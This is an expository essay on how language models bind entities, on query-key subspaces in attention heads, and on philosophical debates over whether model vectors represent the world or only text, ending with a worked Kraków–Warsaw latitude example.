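Relations matter most when a text mentions several things of the same kind. Suppose that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A model that represented only the presence of Alice, Bob, France and Thailand couldn't determine where Bob lives. Tracking which items belong together is called the *binding problem*. The weights can't store these pairings in advance, because a different text could swap the two people.

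Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model adds the same kind of label to both members of a pair. If $f(a)$ is the vector for a person or country and $b(k)$ is the label for pair $k$, the activation is roughly

$$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

with one set of labels for people and a matching set for countries. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose label matches Bob's.

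They tested this in the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. Averaging over many texts cancels the particular names and countries and leaves the difference between the first label and the second. Feng and Steinhardt then used that difference to exchange the labels. The table gives the share of answers that still fitted the original text:

| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
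|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Both, using random vectors | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The important result is in the fourth row. Exchanging either set of labels reverses the answers, but exchanging both restores them, so the answers depend on whether the labels match, not on which labels they are. Similarly, a cloakroom attendant can use any number to identify a coat's owner, as long as the coat and the owner's ticket have the same one.

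*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) shows the same cancellation inside the query-key comparison of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Moving the query-side label towards another pair's label switched the answer 47% of the time. Moving the labels on both sides switched it only 12% of the time, close to the result for random directions. This is very direct evidence for a relation, because each change has an effect alone and the effect disappears when both sides change together.

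### Labels, order and names

The labels may be arbitrary, like ticket numbers, or they may record order, so that Alice and France are both "first". It is hard to tell which with only two pairs. But Feng and Steinhardt found that intermediate labels also work, and that the model confuses labels that lie close together, which we wouldn't expect if the labels were arbitrary.

Researchers also reported that binding doesn't depend on position. They changed the rotary embeddings so that the stored vectors appeared to swap places in the text, and the model's answers hardly changed. This rules out looking up answers by current location, but the model could still be using labels based on order, because it had already written the labels into those vectors.

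Later studies settled on order as the main account, mostly using short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tried longer ones in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They separated three ways of finding an answer by copying the last position's activation from one text into another:

| Pair | Text that receives the activation | Text that supplies it |
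|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | **Ann, pie** |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | **Tim, tea** | Tim, tea |

The questions are about the bold pairs. The model should now answer "jam" if the copied activation holds the position, "second", "ale" if it holds the name Ann, and "pie" if it already holds a pointer to the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

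When the list had 20 pairs, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour. Many of the remaining answers came from pairs close to the correct position. The name and the pointer, which favour one exact pair, compensated for some of this imprecision. Position, name and pointer together predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

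The model needs the pointer because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the position at "tea" can collect information about Tim, but the position at "Tim" can't collect information about tea, which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't look for a "Tim" position marked for tea. It has to get a pointer to Tim from a later position and then use it.

### Finding the subspaces

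If a head matches both order and names, the two should occupy different parts of its queries and keys. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find those parts without training a dictionary. They collect pairs of queries and keys that match in one respect and pairs that don't, while keeping other things equal. For each pair they multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives a small table, and then subtract the average table for mismatches from the average for matches:

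$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top}k \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top}k \mid \text{mismatch}\big]$$

Suppose that a query is $(z, 3)$ and a key is $(z', 2)$, where $z$ and $z'$ are each 1 or −1 equally often and the head looks for keys with the same sign. Then

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

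The constant parts cancel, and the rank of what remains shows that the match uses one dimension. In artificial tasks with known features, the method recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had room for all of them. When the head had too little room, the features overlapped and the counts were wrong.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. They first looked at heads that pick out members of a category from a list, such as all the fruits. In Llama, each of five categories took up one dimension. The set-up nearly guarantees this result, because the query hardly varies when the question always asks for fruits, and a constant query can give only a table of rank one. An intervention gave better evidence that the heads use these dimensions. Swapping a fruit's and an animal's coordinates in the combined five-dimensional subspace moved much of the attention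 from one to the other, far more than swapping them in five random dimensions. Some of the attention didn't move, so the heads also use something else.

One study of binding used lists of nine objects in nine boxes and examined nine heads in Llama that often attended to the right box. Order took up two or three dimensions, and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping the coordinates for either order or identity shifted some of the attention to another box, and swapping both shifted most of it.

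These sizes fit the behaviour that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed. Nine positions could have used up to eight dimensions in this method, but they use only two or three. They therefore can't all be far apart, and because they are also arranged in order, we would expect a model to confuse neighbouring positions. Names have more dimensions and are confused less often. A single head may therefore use an analogue code for order and something closer to a nominal code for names, and compute a relation with both. This interpretation goes a little beyond the evidence, since the heads came from one model and the errors mostly from others.

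### A relation that lasts for one layer

One objection to calling any of this structural representation is that an attention pattern exists only while its layer runs. Later layers receive a sum of copied vectors, each scaled by its attention weight, but not the weights themselves.

After an induction head has run, the vector at the last A contains B, but no record that B followed an earlier A. A head that attended to B for a different reason could have produced exactly the same vector.

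That isn't enough to disqualify it, since a driver who compares two distances on a map and then forgets them has still used the map. A head can also record a relation for later layers to use. When "banana" and "yellow" fit, the concordance heads write a feature for plausible properties at the colour word, and later layers use that feature to answer "Yes". But attention alone can't keep a relation available over many layers. The model has to store it in the residual stream, as a mark such as "preceded by A" or a binding label, and each mark stays at a single position until a head compares it with another.

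### Removing the query weights

The second objection is that the model's behaviour doesn't support interpreting the query matrix as representing what information a position needs and the key matrix as representing what information each position can provide. Karbevski and Mijoski (2025) show this in *W_K, W_V is probably all you need*.

For a layer with one head whose queries are as long as the residual stream, the proof takes a line. Replace the query matrix with the identity $I$, which changes nothing, and the key matrix with $W_K W_Q^{\top}$. Then

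$$x_i\, I\,\big(x_j W_K W_Q^{\top}\big)^{\top} = x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}$$

which is the old score. With several heads, they instead change the coordinates of the whole residual stream and adjust the other weights to fit. This can remove the query matrix from any one layer, provided that the matrix is invertible and the model has no normalisation. Removing it from every layer requires further simplifications, such as sharing the same weights between layers.

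Real models have normalisation, so Karbevski and Mijoski also trained small ones from scratch. After some changes to the training settings, a model with 117 million parameters and no query weights predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 124 million. They ran each version only once and tried no models above 200 million parameters.

"The query matrix detects nouns" isn't a fact about a model, since another set of weights with the same behaviour could do all of that detection through the keys. Claims about the two matrices together are less affected. The attention scores stay the same, and so does the contribution of each pair of features, because the feature directions change along with the residual stream. Cosine similarities between queries and keys can differ between equivalent sets of weights. The −0.47 between countries and their own cities could have been closer to zero, although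 it would still have been negative.

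## Whether these formats represent the world

An attention head that matches "banana" with "yellow" may be tracking a fact about fruit, or only a fact about which words people write together. The same uncertainty applies to the map coordinates and truth directions that probes find. Any of these structures could also help produce the model's output without representing anything, as a gear in a clock turns the hands without standing for anything.

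Suppose that a direction in the residual stream orders four cities as Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Cairo. This order matches their latitudes, how cold they are, how long their days last in June and, probably, how often their names appear near the word "snow". The first three are facts about the world, while the last is a fact about text. The order alone doesn't show which of the four the direction represents.

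### The dictionary and the octopus

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) traces the doubt back to 1990, when Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more words, never to the things they refer to. Harnad was criticising programs that manipulate symbols. A language model computes with vectors, which are less arbitrary than Harnad's symbols because training has shaped their positions. But the training data are still text, so something has to connect the vectors to things outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

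Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a newer version in 2020. In it, two people stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then starts answering one of them in the other's place. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal with one.

One response is that the octopus, or a model, could still build an internal structure that mirrors the world. Iwan Williams examines this response in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He discusses a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who compared the vectors for colour words in three text-trained models with a standard three-dimensional colour scheme. Words for similar colours tended to have similar vectors. The match was modest but statistically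 significant. Williams points out that the ways people use "turquoise" and "navy" may mirror the relations between the colours, in which case a model that had learned only the usage would match the colours as a side effect.

### What a match has to do

Williams holds that a structural correspondence can give a model's states content only if the model exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task. Shea and Mallory apply a similar criterion to attention, but Williams splits the criterion into two conditions that require different evidence.

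The first, *causal sensitivity*, is Shea's requirement that later processing respond to the relations among internal states. Some evidence suggests that language models meet it. In 2024 Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model answering "What is the capital of Poland?" adds a certain vector in some of its layers, which turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to produce "China" gave "Beijing", and "Somalia" gave "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that the model works out the step from France to Paris in an earlier example and then takes the same step from Poland. If so, it would be computing with a relation between vectors.

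The second condition, *success relevance*, is that the model's success must depend on how well the internal structure matches the thing it supposedly represents. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain computed with those distances, the asteroids wouldn't help to explain how the frog catches flies.

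### What counts as success for a language model

Success relevance is harder to apply to a language model because people can describe its task in two ways. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, the news spreads slowly, and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" is then wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict the most likely next word.

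Williams chooses between the descriptions by looking at the history that shaped the model's behaviour. A frog snaps at small dark flying things, but the habit has lasted because those things were usually food, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed. In the first stage of a language model's training, the algorithm scores each predicted token against the actual one, whether or not the text is true. So the task of a model with no other training is to predict text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model using people's ratings of its answers. Raters mark answers down *because* they are false or unhelpful, so on this account a fine-tuned model can have the task of giving true answers.

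A model whose only task is to predict text could still use a representation of the world to do it. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the real capitals and then alter them. Or it might store only which city names tend to follow which country names. To distinguish these possibilities, Williams proposes adjusting the model's vectors to fit the real structure more closely, separately adjusting them to fit the statistics of text, and seeing which change helps the model more. The test needs cases where the real structure and the statistics differ. Williams suggests that "Australia" may appear with "Sydney" more often than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with its capital, "Abuja".

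Chen and colleagues did about half of this in their intervention on place names. Pushing activations away from a city's true coordinates made the models much worse at saying which country it was in, while pushing them towards the true coordinates helped only a little. But they scored answers by truth instead of probability, and they never tried the rival adjustment towards the statistics of text. Williams concludes that learning only from text doesn't rule out content about the world, and that the evidence so far is suggestive but doesn't settle whether any model has such content.

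### Content without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident, and they base their argument mainly on information rather than resemblance. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and focus on *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and what it is about. For a state to be grounded in this sense, it must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying that information was useful.

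People perceive rainstorms and write about them, and training on that writing links a model's states indirectly to rainstorms. People also rely on such chains when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books. Williams objects that people constantly write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This objection seems stronger against treating the word as a signal of a nearby coconut than against the idea that a large body of writing carries information about what coconuts are like.

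For the second ingredient, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mostly on fine-tuning, which favours internal states that help the model give accurate answers. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where a model like Othello-GPT can predict legal moves better by tracking the board.

On this account, a body and senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. A model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels if nothing in its training favoured representing anything beyond them. Connecting a language model to a robot adds nothing if a separate controller moves the robot and the language model's states remain unchanged.

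Coelho Mollo and Millière added a case that had become more important in a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models learn from images, language and records of a robot's movements together. Training selects at least some of their internal states because they help to choose actions that have the right effect on the world. The post also raises two questions that the original argument left open. The first is whether the content belongs to the model or to the whole system when a language model is combined with memory, search and other tools. The second is whether a model's states track features of the world that no human concept matches, which is possible because its training is so unlike a human life. If they do, a probe for "latitude" would find only the nearest human equivalent.

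Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of four kinds of theories of representation, based on information, causes, structure and selected function. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a conference abstract, raises what is probably the most serious difficulty for all such arguments. What training selects for has to depend on how the world is, but human ratings depend on what people believe about the world. If Poland moved its capital, raters who hadn't heard about the change would go on rewarding "Warsaw", and the model's states might then represent human opinion about Poland instead of Poland.

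Schoolchildren also learn capitals from teachers who can be wrong, and we still take their beliefs to be about the capitals rather than the teacher. But children have other contact with the world that a model trained only on text and ratings lacks, so it is less clear whether the model represents the world or its raters' opinions. This difficulty is smaller when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when developers train a model to write programs and a computer tests whether they run correctly.

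Others think the account's requirements are too weak. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the 2026 post, observes that engineers also tune an ordinary industrial controller until its internal states guide it successfully. The account may well imply that such a controller has states about temperature or pressure. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because they don't claim that grounded states bring understanding or a mind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore questions what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding does at least provide a standard for when an internal state is wrong, which a theory of representation needs in any case.

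### Models of text

Klein's view that language models model a corpus is compatible with a vector inside the model being about Warsaw. Klein accepts that language models represent the world, and even that they must represent facts about linguistic structure. The disagreement is about why their language resembles ours. One explanation is that they have acquired the capacities that people used to write the training text. Klein's explanation is that they have learned the regular ways in which one piece of text leads to another. Butterflies, hummingbirds and the Australian honey possum all have long tongues, and the shape of flowers explains this better than any family likeness does. Similarly, Klein thinks the structure of the corpus explains why two very different kinds of system produce similar text. Much human writing also requires little more than learning these regularities. For example,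 the writer of a university email about delayed microphones follows a pattern absorbed from other emails.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, defends a text-only view, starting from the philosophy of scientific models. An inaccurate map of Lisbon misrepresents Lisbon, but someone who uses a good map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is *misusing* it, since the map is not about Brussels. Ruyant argues that resemblance can't decide what a map represents, because then a bad enough map would represent nothing, and that the user's intentions can't either, because then misuse would be impossible. Ruyant concludes that norms of appropriate use decide, and that makers, institutions or settled practice can set these norms.

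By this standard, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define when they filter the training data and fine-tune the model. A conversation with a chatbot is an imaginary member of that class. It can become real text when someone adopts it, much as a bridge design is a fiction until someone builds the bridge. Treating the output as a direct description of the world then applies the model to the wrong target, and invented facts are not a defect in the model.

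Ruyant gives three reasons why the class consists of texts, not things in the world. The makers call these systems language models, they train them on text, and the tokens often stand for fragments of words. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and no part of the world corresponds to "ired". The third reason applies only to the input, because early layers combine such fragments into a vector for the whole word. The appeal to makers' norms can also support the opposite view, since Ruyant counts factual constraints among the things that make a text appropriate, and developers who fine-tune for accuracy seem to be setting a norm about the world.

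More fundamentally, Ruyant discusses what a whole model represents for its users, while Williams discusses what a vector represents for the rest of the model. These can differ: many scientists think that place cells in a rat's brain represent places, even though the cells have no users or makers. Like Ruyant, Kieval (2026) treats networks as tools. *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* argues that generic networks fall short of scientific representation, partly because their users skip the interpretive work that normally ties a scientific model to its target.

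Nina Poth and Annika Schuster think the word "representation" causes trouble. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Poth and Schuster hold that representation in AI differs fundamentally from representation in cognitive science and the philosophy of science in its content, its ability to misrepresent, and its use. Millière and Buckner also observe that machine-learning researchers often apply the word to any activation pattern that correlates with the input or passes something between layers. In that loose sense, "the model represents latitude" may mean only that a probe can recover latitude, and nothing in the model could misrepresent it.

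John Krakauer and William Ramsey similarly argue that, in the study of brains, an explanation in which a neural state only causes the next step often predicts as much as one in which the state represents something. The same challenge applies to language models. Many of the interventions described so far show that changing an activation changes the output, but this would also happen if the activation caused the output without representing anything.

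### Room for error

On most philosophical theories, a representation differs from a mere cause because it can be wrong. Millière and Buckner explain why it is hard for a theory to account for such errors. Suppose that a frog's neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. A theory also has to specify what the state is *for*, usually by appealing to a history of selection. If the state's function is to detect flies, then the frog misrepresents a bee when the bee triggers that state.

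Once a theory supplies such a standard, researchers can look for misrepresentation directly, as they did in the early study of singular and plural verbs. When a model makes a mistake, Millière and Buckner would check that a probe decodes the wrong value from the activation, then correct only that value and see whether the mistake disappears. If it did, the result would also help to answer Krakauer and Ramsey, because the correction has to match the content of the state, whereas any change might disturb a state that is merely a cause.

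### Two cities in three formats

We can apply the same test to a question about geography, where each format can fail in a different way. Suppose a model is asked whether Kraków is north or south of Warsaw. The answer is south, because Kraków is at 50.1 degrees north and Warsaw is at 52.2.

The token supplies the *reference*. If "Warsaw" is a single token, its number is arbitrary and doesn't encode where the city is. By Ruyant's reasoning, the number stands only for a string of letters, and the only possible mistake at this stage is for the tokeniser to produce the wrong number. The city that the string refers to depends on how people use it. Millière and Buckner describe theories on which a name refers through a chain of uses that leads back to the naming of the thing, and some philosophers think that a model can inherit such a chain from its training text. Once attention has added the context,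 the model can also make a mistake about reference, since there is another Warsaw in Indiana and the model might retrieve the wrong one.

A pair of directions, one for latitude and one for longitude, encodes *magnitudes*, so an error along either has a size. If the model places Kraków at a latitude of 54.4 degrees, about level with Gdańsk, it is 4.3 degrees too far north. But whether a value is wrong depends on how the model uses the direction. If every city were five degrees too high and later layers corrected for the offset, the model would not be misplacing them. A direction that no later operation reads can't misplace a city. In Mallory's terms, it would be a dimension of the medium but not of the format.

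A comparison supplies the *relation*, and one attention head could in principle compute it. Let the query at "Kraków" be (50.1, 1) and the key at "Warsaw" be (1, −52.2). Their dot product is the difference in latitude:

$$50.1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-52.2) = -2.1$$

Suppose that Warsaw is the only city the head can attend to, and that the softmax has an extra term of 1 in its denominator, like the learned one in gpt-oss. Leaving aside the division by the square root, the weight on "Warsaw" is then

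$$\frac{e^{-2.1}}{1 + e^{-2.1}} \approx 0.11$$

If Kraków were misplaced at 54.4, the score would be 2.2 and the weight 0.90. A high weight would therefore mean "further north than Warsaw". This head is invented, and the probe studies of place names don't test for anything like it.

The table shows how errors in the three formats affect the answer:

| What is wrong | Latitude for Warsaw | Latitude for Kraków | Difference | Answer |
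|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.2 | 50.1 | −2.1 | South |
| Reference: "Warsaw" taken as the one in Indiana | 41.2 | 50.1 | 8.9 | North |
| Magnitude: Kraków misplaced | 52.2 | 54.4 | 2.2 | North |
| Magnitude: both cities five degrees too high | 57.2 | 55.1 | −2.1 | South |
| Relation: the cities swap roles in the comparison | 52.2 | 50.1 | 2.1 | North |

Three faults produce the same wrong answer, and one produces the right answer from a wrong map. Probing and correcting each stage could distinguish these faults. If the probe gives 54.4 for Kraków and changing the activation to encode 50.1 corrects the answer, the fault was in the magnitude. If the probe gives the correct latitude for both cities, the fault lies in the comparison or later. If it gives 41.2 for Warsaw, replacing the vector with one from a text clearly about Poland should help.

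These corrections would show that the model has made a mistake about *something*, but its map might still represent word use rather than geography. Cities that people often mention together could end up with similar vectors, wherever they are. London and New York are a useful pair for Williams's experiment because writers probably mention them together far more often than London and Rennes, a much closer city in Brittany. Moving London's vector towards New York's would make the map fit text better but fit the globe worse. To test how the model compares latitudes, researchers could ask about pairs of villages that nobody is likely to have compared in writing. A model that had only stored sentences such as "Kraków is in the south of Poland" would have little basis for an answer, while one that subtracts latitudes should do about as well as its latitudes allow.
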